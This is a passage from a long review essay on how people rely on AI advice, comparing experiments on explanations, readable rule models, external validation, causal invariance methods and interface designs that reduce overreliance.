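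Money mattered too. In the fourth experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Let *e* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *c* the chance that a check will then lead to the right answer, *b* the value of being right and *k* the cost of checking in time and effort. Checking is worthwhile if

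e × c × b > k

If the advice is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth ten cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. The inequality also implies that people have less reason to check a model as it becomes more accurate. If the advice is wrong one time in a hundred, checking is worth only half a cent even at the higher rate, so people may accept most of the remaining mistakes. That can be sensible for mazes, but it is dangerous in medicine, where a single mistake may kill someone.

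A route through a maze is also unusually easy to check, because everyone knows it can't pass through a wall. Mistakes in predictions about patients or defendants are rarely visible before the outcome is known.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model's explanation of its answer is usually an argument that the answer is right. The argument may have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer. It may still be useful if it helps people judge whether the answer is correct, but results from experiments published since 2025 differ on how often it does.

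*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious model whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources.

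Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and they reduced reliance on wrong ones. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when the explanation was consistent, and even less than when there was no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and those contradictions had occurred naturally, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the result.

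Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how people judged answers to questions they could not answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam, together with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material with the answers. The number of wrong answers each group accepted can be calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and for right answers accepted.

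| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their data only partly support this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about five percentage points and acceptance of right answers by 14. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the five-point increase could easily be due to chance.

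The paper's measure of the problem, "false trust", adds to the confusion. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and the paper says that explanations increased it. In the paper's own table, however, false trust is highest (47.3%) for people who saw only the answer. The paper attributes this to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but everyone in the experiment had that limitation. False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 50% in this experiment and would have one of 5% with an AI that is right 95% of the time, although their overreliance is 100% in both cases.

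Showing people arguments on both sides gave the most promising result. They accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group and more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that when a language model's guess was wrong, people were more accurate if they had read its arguments for each of two possible answers. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

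The same study shows that conversation can make overreliance harder to measure. The researchers examined 72 conversations after which people answered correctly even though the initial guess of the model, an early version of GPT-3.5, was wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation and did not clearly contradict itself later, so these cases don't show people resisting wrong advice.

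The clearest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used LSAT questions, as Bansal and colleagues had. It compared four kinds of support:

| Support | Right predictions accepted | Right answers despite a wrong prediction | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
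| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI's predictions were right on 60% of the questions. Only the people given explanations from a language model did better than they would have by accepting every prediction. Simple persuasion cannot explain this result, because it would have made them worse at recovering from wrong predictions.

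The percentages are consistent with about 20 people in each group answering ten questions, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. It is also unclear why explanations for the same kind of question did harm in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Perhaps a detailed argument about an LSAT question gives readers something to check, since they have the passage and the possible answers in front of them. The arguments in the older experiment were at most two sentences long, so they may have given readers less to check.

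### Why some explanations help and others do harm

The experiments fit together better when we ask what would have revealed the mistake to a participant.

| Explanation | What could reveal the mistake | Effect on acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Charts and similar candidates (Correll and colleagues) | Almost nothing on the screen | Increased |
| Highlighted words in beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | The rest of the review | Increased |
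| Heatmaps for clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | Marks on the bones instead of the lungs | No clear change |
| Written directions (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | A move through a wall, after much tracing | No clear change |
| Highlighted route in a large maze (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | A line through a wall | Reduced |
| Contradictory text (Kim and colleagues) | Statements that cannot all be true | Reduced |

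The evidence is strongest for the effort of checking, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied that effort while keeping the task and the mistakes the same. The other rows come from different tasks and different kinds of participants, so comparisons between them are only suggestive. Explanations that expose mistakes may also be uncommon in practice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems, which found that most gave shallow and inadequate explanations.

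The role of expertise is less certain. The law students recognised a forbidden feature as soon as they read its name. The clinicians knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, but most of the harm from the biased models remained even when the heatmaps marked bones. Expertise may therefore help only when the explanation describes the fault in terms the expert already uses. Palod and colleagues found that the model's reasoning, in full or in summary, helped most with problems participants found familiar, while arguments on both sides helped most when participants doubted they could solve the problem. None of these experiments gave experts and novices the same explanation of the same mistake, which would test the role of expertise much better.

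Counts of studies are also inconclusive. Raees and Papangelis classify the effects of many kinds of intervention, including explanations, on whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. They count seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. Their review does not combine effect sizes, and an average over such different tasks might not mean much. Explanations that gave examples or listed important features were among the interventions without a clear effect. Several of the successful interventions made people think harder about the advice before they accepted it.

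A readable rule makes it easy to check which features a model uses, so it should expose a mistake like the bar exam rule. Some mistakes are still hard to check. A doctor can confirm in seconds that the COVID-19 tree predicts death for a patient with an LDH of 400, but would need the records of hundreds of other patients to find out how often that prediction is wrong.

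## Whether being able to read a rule is a reason to trust it

The argument for trusting readable rules has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A reader can see which features a model uses.
2. A reader who sees a wrong one will notice.
3. Therefore, a rule that survives reading is probably right.

The argument against has the same shape:

1. People accept readable models more readily than opaque ones.
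2. They do so whether or not the model is right.
3. Therefore, readability produces unwarranted trust, which is confidence beyond what the evidence of a model's accuracy supports.

"Right" here means accurate enough for a particular use. The asthma rule, for example, was right for predicting deaths in hospital and wrong for deciding whom to send home.

### The case for trust

Rudin makes the strongest case for readable models, partly from her own work on New York City's power grid. Her team had to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, using records that included dispatchers' typed notes and data on cables from the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Performance improved significantly when the team interpreted the results and reprocessed the data, because this exposed errors in the records and false assumptions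 about where the data came from. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she adds that power engineers could comment on the simple models, which helped the team correct the data.

Readers can also see what a model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin points out that many judges may not know this. If they could read the model, they would see the omission and could allow for it.

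Short models are also easier to use without mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, about 73% of forms will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With a rule list that needs only age, sex and the number of priors, about 3% of forms will.

These advantages would matter less if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin argues that they usually aren't when outcomes are noisy, meaning that cases with the same features can turn out differently. Noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, so analysts use simpler ones, many of which perform about equally well. With so many good models, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. She does not extend this argument to recognising images or processing language, where complex neural networks dominate.

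Even on tabular data, a readable model can be somewhat less accurate than an opaque one. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable additive model. Out of 100 pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, the opaque model would rank about two more correctly.

Rudin's argument also limits what a reader can conclude from a readable model, because equally accurate models can conflict over which features matter. Breiman used this point against statisticians who treated a well-fitting model as a description of nature. Rudin accepts it and recommends other methods for studying causes. Her defence therefore supports using a readable model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the model describes how the world works.

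### What readers see and what they notice

Readers can see which features a model uses when the model is a short rule list. This is much harder with the models in the pneumonia project, some of which combined the votes of hundreds of rules. Even with a short list, readers may not know from a feature's name what else the feature stands for.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested whether explanations help people notice that a model is biased. Some participants worked with a biased model that used a protected feature directly, and others with one that used a proxy, a feature that carries some of the same information. Explanations helped people recognise the unfairness when the model used the protected feature but had no significant effect when it used the proxy. They also made people's decisions less equal between men and women, so recognising a fault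 did not reliably stop people from following the model.

Rudin's example of a fault that readers would catch is less convincing than it looks. Zech and colleagues found that a neural network for chest X-rays was using the word "portable", which appeared on images from mobile machines. Rudin says that this would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, but Zech and colleagues noticed it in an opaque one. A doctor might also find the rule "if the X-ray is portable, predict pneumonia" sensible, because hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. The doctor would see the danger only by considering that another hospital may use the machines differently.

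Readers therefore need knowledge from outside the rule to notice an error, and sometimes nobody has it. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical comparison of ways to deal with opaque medical models, points out that many diseases have no known biological markers. For those diseases, even experts can find it hard to tell whether a link is causal or spurious. Errors that agree with what experts believe are harder still to catch, as the COVID-19 tree showed.

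Prior knowledge can also lead readers to reject rules that are right. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of cancer and death than those who did not. If a program had learned from earlier records that these supplements were dangerous, many doctors would probably have dismissed the rule as an artefact.

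Despite these objections, reading a rule can give some reason to trust it. A reader who knows the subject and how the data were produced will catch some faults that a test on the same data would miss, so a rule that passes this check is more likely to be right than it was before. How much more likely depends on how often wrong rules also pass.

### Reading as a test

Reading a rule can be treated like a medical test, which sometimes misses an illness and sometimes raises a false alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a pass:

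odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right rules that pass / share of wrong rules that pass)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If right and wrong rules pass equally often, it is 1 and reading tells us nothing.

Suppose someone is 70% confident that a rule is right, which is odds of 7 to 3. A reader who approves 90% of right rules and 60% of wrong ones then approves it. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise to 3.5 to 1, or about 78% confidence. If the rule had instead passed a stricter test, one that passes 90% of right rules and only 10% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio would be 9 and confidence would rise from 70% to about 95%.

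| Test | Right rules that pass | Wrong rules that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% |
| Stricter test | 90% | 10% | 95% | 21% |

These pass rates are illustrative, not measured, and real ones would vary with the reader and the subject. In this example, a pass adds only eight percentage points to the original 70%, while a fail subtracts 33. An informed reader's objection can therefore be a good reason to investigate a rule even if the same reader's approval is a poor reason to use it.

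Suppose a reader distrusts anything surprising, and so approves only 65% of right rules while still approving 60% of wrong ones. That reader's approval would raise confidence that a rule is right from 70% to only 72%.

Asking more readers to check the rules may not help. Imagine 100 rules, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Readers accept 90% of the right rules. Half of the wrong rules are odd, and readers accept only 20% of those. The other half are plausible, and readers accept them all. After one reading, 63 right rules, three odd ones and 15 plausible but wrong ones remain. A second reader with the same knowledge will reject most of the three odd rules but none of the 15 plausible ones. If that reader also rejects a tenth of the remaining right rules, about 78% of the accepted rules are right, the same as after the first reading. A reader with different knowledge, such as a nurse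 who knows why patients wear yellow wristbands, would help more.

### The case against trust

Evidence is mixed on whether people are more willing to accept a model they can read. In the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people said they were slightly more confident in the simplest readable model but did not follow it more closely than an opaque one. Readability can also reduce acceptance, as it did among the law students who saw that a bail model used race and gender.

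Explanations do not always increase trust. Afroogh and colleagues describe research on chatbots that apologised for sexist behaviour. When the apology explained the behaviour, for example by mentioning the training data, people tended to see it as an excuse. In other cases, detailed explanations lowered trust by alerting people to a system's limitations, which may be what an explanation should do.

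There is better evidence that people accept explanations regardless of their merit. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. In an experiment by Correll and colleagues, people also agreed more with a discriminatory model when they were given more explanatory material.

But a placebo explanation is not a readable model, and the participants in the bar exam experiment never saw the rule that made the predictions. Afroogh and colleagues criticize post hoc explanations of complex systems and expressly exclude inherently readable models. Their evidence shows that an explanation of a model can lead to unwarranted trust, but not that people would trust the model if they could read it.

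Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not necessarily follow. Trust is unwarranted only if it exceeds what the evidence supports. In the example above, someone whose confidence in a rule rises from 70% to 78% after reading it has made no mistake, even though they would also have accepted most wrong rules. Someone whose confidence rises to 95% is 17 percentage points more confident than the evidence supports. Nguyen's argument about clarity suggests how this overconfidence could do harm, since people who feel that a rule is clear may see no need to test it more strictly.

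Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that people more readily believe explanations that confirm what they already think. They compare this bias to the way many researchers misunderstand and misuse p-values, which they argue is not a good reason to abandon significance tests. They propose training to reduce the bias, and note that European rules already regulate the training of people who use medical devices. But these rules are not evidence that the training works.

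### Tested accuracy instead of understanding

Some critics reject the debate's assumption that people need to understand a model before they rely on it. Grote calls this position reliabilism and credits the philosopher Alex John London with first stating it in medicine, in 2019. London argues that doctors should judge machine-learning models by the same standards as other treatments, preferably in randomised trials. Doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why, so demanding explanations would hold models to a higher standard than drugs.

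The history of medicine offers some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. This theory was easy to understand, but trials showed it was false.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about explanations of predictions for individual patients. Cinà and colleagues summarise its objection as being that users often cannot tell whether such an explanation makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation in diverse populations instead. They still see a use for explanations, which should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and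 biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on Ghassemi's work.

Afroogh and colleagues likewise want experts to verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and then certify the system. They compare this with paracetamol, which people have used safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. Users would rely on the certificate, much as patients rely on a drug regulator. But Afroogh and colleagues also say people could prefer simple, understandable models where these perform well enough.

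A good test result is a better reason to trust a readable rule than a clear explanation is. A hospital has more reason to rely on an opaque model that has done well on the hospital's own patients than on a three-question decision tree that nobody has tested there.

Deciding how much testing is enough is harder. Durán and Jongsma, whose version of reliabilism Grote also examines, base trust on validation, robustness checks, a record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Grote finds these conditions too vague. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model only slightly better than a very poor one could count as reliable.

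### Conditions that nobody has tested

A rule's accuracy on a test depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose 2% of the patients in a test have kidney disease, and a rule is correct for 95% of all the patients. The rule could be wrong for every patient with kidney disease and correct for about 97% of the others. In a clinic where 20% of patients have kidney disease, its accuracy would then be only about 78%. A test that included no patients with kidney disease would not measure the rule's accuracy on them.

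Grote argues that differences between hospitals weaken the comparison between AI models and drugs. Researchers often assume that a drug tested on all the relevant groups of patients will have similar effects elsewhere, but a model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the equipment or record-keeping is different. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable.

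Cinà and colleagues add that clinical trials are expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and quickly go out of date. They see no need to choose between testing and explaining, because researchers can test every model thoroughly and also ask whether it makes sense. They don't conclude from the problems with trials that doctors should use untested models.

Reading the rule is useful here because it doesn't require any test cases. Someone who reads the rule in the kidney example can see that it never mentions kidney disease and ask a specialist whether it should.

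Reading is therefore an easy way to decide which rules to test. Cinà and colleagues suggest using it to discard medically implausible models before a trial. At the illustrative pass rates above, a reader who screened 100 rules would reject 19, 12 of them wrong and seven right. That would save 19 trials but lose seven good rules. If trials are expensive, this could be worthwhile, especially if the researchers look again at any rejected rule that did unusually well on the data.

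Grote notes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work under new conditions. An opaque model may do well because its training data covered nearly every situation it will be used in, and a readable one may fail because conditions have changed in a way its readers don't know about.

*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial from September 2026, treats accuracy, medical plausibility, users' understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties. Evidence of one is a reason to investigate the others but does not establish them. For models that incorporate expert knowledge, the editorial also recommends testing in situations where that knowledge is incomplete or inappropriate.

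When a readable model and an opaque one have done equally well in the same tests, the readable one is better because people can look for faults the tests missed. The choice is harder when the opaque model is more accurate. Grote prefers models that people understand reasonably well and that work consistently in different settings, even if others do better under ideal conditions, but he acknowledges that this may be a value judgement. The choice also depends on evidence, because a readable model tested in only one hospital has not yet been shown to work consistently.

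## Checks that catch a wrong readable rule

People who only read a readable model miss many wrong rules, so they need other checks. Some test the rule itself, for instance on patients from another hospital. Others change how people use the rule, for instance by having them judge a case before they see the rule's prediction.

### Tests in other places and periods

External validation is the most direct way to find out whether a rule works outside its training data. For example, it showed that the COVID-19 tree was unreliable at admission.

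A team with only one data set can approximate such a test by splitting the records by age or date instead of at random. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained models on patients aged up to 75 and tested them on older ones, then trained on patients admitted before 2014 and tested on later admissions. Splitting by date is closer to real use, because a model in use makes predictions about patients who come after its training data. But it reveals a change of practice only if the change happened before the records end. It would not have revealed the change in how yellow wristbands were used, because the hospital began using them for lunch sittings months after the data were collected.

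Small samples are another weakness, especially for rare outcomes. A rule that detects 18 of 20 deaths might have a true detection rate anywhere from 70% to 97%, and including more survivors in the test wouldn't narrow that range.

The records must also show where each case came from. If one hospital sends mostly severe cases, a model may learn to recognise that hospital's records instead of the illness. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests models for this problem by changing the link between source and outcome. It warns that nobody can identify such a change if the source is unrecorded and no other feature stands in for it.

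External validation also fails to catch a rule like the one about asthma, which predicts well but misleads people who act on it.

### Cases that separate a marker from a cause

A tester who already suspects a marker doesn't have to wait for data from another hospital. On the ward, wristbands and infections nearly always go together, so a random sample of patients hardly distinguishes them. The tester can instead pick equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients, with wristbands on half of each group. In that sample the wristband rule is right half the time, while the water rule is still right 90% of the time. The 10,000 training records contain about 250 infected patients without wristbands and about 250 uninfected patients with them, enough for a test with 1,000 patients.

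*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) used a similar stress test on census data. It varied the share of people above a certain level of education and measured accuracy for each mix. With standard training, average accuracy stayed near 55% across the mixes, which hid an accuracy below 10% for the worst-served group.

A stress test measures how much harm a broken link would do, not how likely the link is to break. It also requires someone to suspect the right feature, which is easier with a readable model because its conditions list the features to test.

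### Rules that hold in several environments

A learner can also look for unstable links by itself if the data come from several environments, such as hospitals with different habits. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the idea that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. Their method tests every set of features. A set S passes if the distribution of the outcome Y, given those features, is the same in all environments:

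P(Y | S) in environment 1 = P(Y | S) in environment 2 = …

The method then reports only the features that appear in every set that passes.

Suppose drinking contaminated water has the same effect on patients in two wards. On ward 1, half the patients drank the water, and wristbands match infections in 95% of cases. On ward 2, 30% drank it, and wristbands match infections in only 70% of cases.

| Features used | Patients compared | Infected on ward 1 | Infected on ward 2 | Does the set pass? |
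|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 50% | 34% | no |
| Water | Those who drank it | 90% | 90% | yes |
| Wristband | Those who wear one | 95% | 55% | no |
| Both | Those who wear one but did not drink | 68% | 21% | no |

The share infected among those who did not drink is also the same on both wards, at 10%. Only the set with water alone passes, so the method reports water as a cause. If the two wards had identical habits, every set would pass, including the empty one, and the method would report nothing. The method therefore relies on differences between hospitals, which are a nuisance for most learners. Peters and colleagues mainly consider cases without hidden confounders, which is a strong assumption for medical records.

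A set of features can pass the stability test even if some of them are not causes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a set also passes if it contains all the direct causes plus other features that are not effects of the outcome. The direct causes are the smallest set that passes. Patel also found that two natural ways of testing for stability were badly miscalibrated, and that even the better test he chose rejected stable sets too often. A stable model can also be inaccurate. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) points out that a model that guesses at random is equally bad everywhere, so it counts as stable.

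*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to readable rules of the form "if A and B and C, predict yes". The learner adds one condition at a time, rejecting any condition that would exclude cases whose outcomes differ between environments. It stops when the outcomes of the remaining cases no longer differ between environments.

In a simulation, the outcome had two causes and one effect, and the effect predicted it better than the causes did. Ordinary decision trees never relied on the causes alone in 100 runs, while the new learner did so in 96% to 99% of runs, with up to seven irrelevant features in the data. An older method that tests every set of features did equally well with five irrelevant features but failed completely with seven.

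On real data, the gain in stability had a price. The table compares the learner's errors with those of the version that ignores environments.

| Prediction task | Error of ordinary learner | Error of stable-rule learner |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving food stamps | 19% | 19% |
| High income | 27% | 32% |
| Solving a school problem | 7% | 11% |
| College completion | 8% | 11% |
| Return to hospital with diabetes | 38% | 46% |
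| Use of health care | 27% | 34% |

Godon and colleagues split each data set at random, so the test cases came from the same environments as the training cases. The table therefore shows how much performance drops when a model avoids unstable features, but it could not have shown a benefit in a new environment.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested models in new environments. Models using every feature beat models restricted to causes, and lost no more accuracy in a new environment. Learning methods designed to find stable relations did no better than ordinary methods given only the causal features. Nastl and Hardt chose those features by judgement and were strict. To predict hospital deaths, they accepted only five of 7,491 features, so that model's loss of accuracy is unsurprising. But a model given a broader selection of 1,445 features also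 did worse than one given all of them.

*CAFE* (2026) reports the opposite result for a system that uses approximate causal knowledge to construct features without excluding other features. Under artificial shifts, the system's performance fell a quarter to a third as much as the best rival methods' did. The researchers designed those shifts to leave causal relations intact, which favours such a system. It also kept 91% to 95% of its original performance under real changes of state and year, which is more convincing evidence.

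These findings can be reconciled if causal features win only when conditions change a great deal, which is also what Nastl and Hardt saw in their own simulations. Developers rarely know in advance how large the change will be. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, therefore studied what happens when developers keep several candidate models and choose between them with a few labelled cases from the new place. For linear models, they proved that the number of local cases needed is roughly

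n ≈ log(number of candidates) / Δ

where Δ is the gap in error between the best candidate and its rivals. With far fewer cases, no method can choose reliably.

In the ward too, a small local test is good at preventing the worst mistakes. After the wristbands change their meaning, a test on just 20 local patients will favour the water rule more than 99% of the time. If the match between wristbands and infection had fallen only to 92%, a hospital would need about 1,100 patients to have a 95% chance of picking the better rule, but a wrong choice would lower accuracy by only two percentage points.

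### Constraints from expert knowledge

Experts can also forbid certain rules before learning starts. A common constraint is that predicted risk must not fall as a given test value rises. For example, if two patients differ only in LDH, the one with the higher LDH must not get the lower predicted risk.

This constraint protects against chance patterns in small data sets. If the three patients with the highest LDH all happened to survive, an unconstrained tree might add the branch "if LDH is above 900, predict survival", which the constraint rules out. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) describes the same danger in clinical rules written by a language model. The rule generator was more likely to mistake local noise for a stable pattern when it had little data.

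A constraint catches only errors that contradict what the experts know. The COVID-19 tree would have passed, because it predicts worse outcomes for patients with higher LDH, higher CRP and fewer lymphocytes, as doctors expect. Constraints can also be wrong. A low heart rate can be dangerous too, so a constraint that only lets predicted risk rise with heart rate would underestimate the danger to some patients.

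### Several rules instead of one

Showing experts several rules from the Rashomon set would at least show them that the data do not single out one rule. A simple way to find rival rules is to repeat the learning on different random parts of the data and see which conditions reappear. *MOSS* (2025) treats this kind of stability as a third aim for rule sets, which competes with accuracy and shortness. It argues that people are unlikely to trust a learner whose rules change greatly when the data change slightly. But a spurious feature can also be stable. For example, the wristband would reappear in the rules learned from nearly every sample from the ward.

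No experiment seems to have tested whether experts choose better rules when they see several. They might choose worse ones. Suppose each wrong rule has a 60% chance of seeming right to an expert, as in the earlier illustration. If the expert sees five wrong rules and these chances are independent, at least one will seem right 99% of the time. An expert who picks the most plausible rule from a long list therefore learns little from its plausibility. Collecting cases where the rules disagree would be more useful.

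### Making people judge first

The remaining checks leave the rule as it is and try to make its users more careful. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to keep people from agreeing with an AI too quickly. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some saw it only if they clicked a button, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

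These designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject them. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

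The result fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people check advice when checking is worth the effort. But the participants could see the meal and knew something about food. Thinking first helps less when someone can't judge the case independently, such as a new nurse who doesn't know why patients wear wristbands.

### Flagging unusual cases

Software can warn users when a case differs from those in the training data. In the apartment experiments, a message about unusual apartments helped people correct the model's mistakes, but the researchers had chosen those apartments themselves, whereas an automatic warning system would have to detect them. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025) reports that single trees produced by its method were often significantly better at detecting unusual cases than the best earlier methods.

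Flagging individual cases misses a change that leaves each case looking normal. Half the patients on the ward wear wristbands, as they did before the lunch sittings. Patients who wore a wristband but did not drink the water made up 7% of the training cases, so one such patient does not look unusual. Their share has since risen to 25%, which somebody would notice only by looking at many patients together. A hospital should therefore monitor combinations of features over time as well as flagging single patients.

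### Stating the model's limits

Developers often try to prevent overreliance by telling users where a model fails. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 418 people in Britain with no special medical training. Participants saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each shown with a model's melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score, which was low if the picture differed from the training data. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

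Beforehand, one group received only basic information. Three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The last group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could greatly change the prediction.

Telling people about this weakness affected their ratings of individual predictions, mainly in comparison with the group that had only basic information, but the differences were inconsistent. It had no reliable effect on their answers to a general questionnaire about trust. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. People's ratings also did not get closer to the model's real performance as they saw more cases.

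Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than what they had been told. The set of pictures a participant saw, one of five, explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the model's real performance, while the introduction explained another 3%. Part of that contrast comes from the measure itself, because even if everyone gave every prediction the same rating, people who saw a set where the model was less accurate would be further off. In the raw trust ratings, the pictures explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction explained 5.4%.

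The study does not show whether a warning stops people from following wrong advice, because the participants never had to make a diagnosis. It also does not show whether the reliability score helped, because every participant saw it.

### Letting people correct the model

Some models let users change an intermediate step and see how this affects the output. A concept model first predicts features that people can name, such as whether a patch of skin is scaly, and then uses them to predict a diagnosis. If the model wrongly marks the skin as scaly, a doctor can correct this with a slider, and the model will update its diagnosis.

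Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave such a model to 12 doctors with expertise in skin disease. Each diagnosed ten pictures, on which the model was right 70% of the time. All of them could make corrections, but only seven did. In cases without corrections, doctors agreed with the model 82% of the time, about 12 percentage points above its accuracy. In cases with corrections, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time, four points below its accuracy.

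Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections helped doctors trust the model about as much as it deserved. A simpler explanation is that disagreement may have led to the corrections, because doctors probably used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis. The paper's figures also imply that only about 32 of the 120 diagnoses involved a correction.

Agreeing with a model as often as the model is right is a weak standard. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and a model is right about seven of ten patients. A doctor who accepts its three wrong diagnoses and four of its right ones agrees with it 70% of the time but is right about only four patients. In the experiment, doctors who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time and those who made none were right 78.0% of the time, so the results do not show that corrections improved their diagnoses.

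In a larger study, 104 laypeople played blackjack with advice from a similar model. When people made corrections, they agreed with the model in 87% of cases, compared with 77% when they made none, but they did not play significantly better. Being able to adjust the model may have led some of them to trust it too much.

The doctors' changes to the concepts made them more accurate overall, but only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The model evidently did not use the concepts as the doctors expected. A rule list would make this visible, because readers can see which conditions lead to which prediction.

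### Repairing a tree one question at a time

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) combines a readable decision tree with a language model, called the judge, that answers the tree's questions. Each question is in plain words, and the judge answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". Reviewers can see the path behind every decision, correct a single answer and run the tree again. The corrected answers then serve as training data for the judge.

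One tree enforced a Chinese rule that bans advertising that products make people taller but exempts claims about children's growth. The tree missed an advertisement for a "height-growth artifact" made of seaweed calcium. The path showed that the judge had detected the height claim but had also classified it, with a probability of 0.51, as being about children, whom the text never mentioned. When a reviewer changed that answer, the tree flagged the violation.

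On 8,276 questions about whether a written rule applies to somebody, the readable tree was almost as accurate (67.7%) as asking the same judge directly (68.2%). On a test of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, repairs raised accuracy from 82.0% to 86.2%. About two-thirds of that gain came from adjusting the threshold for accepting an answer, and the rest from rewording 14 questions and retraining the judge on 83 corrected answers.

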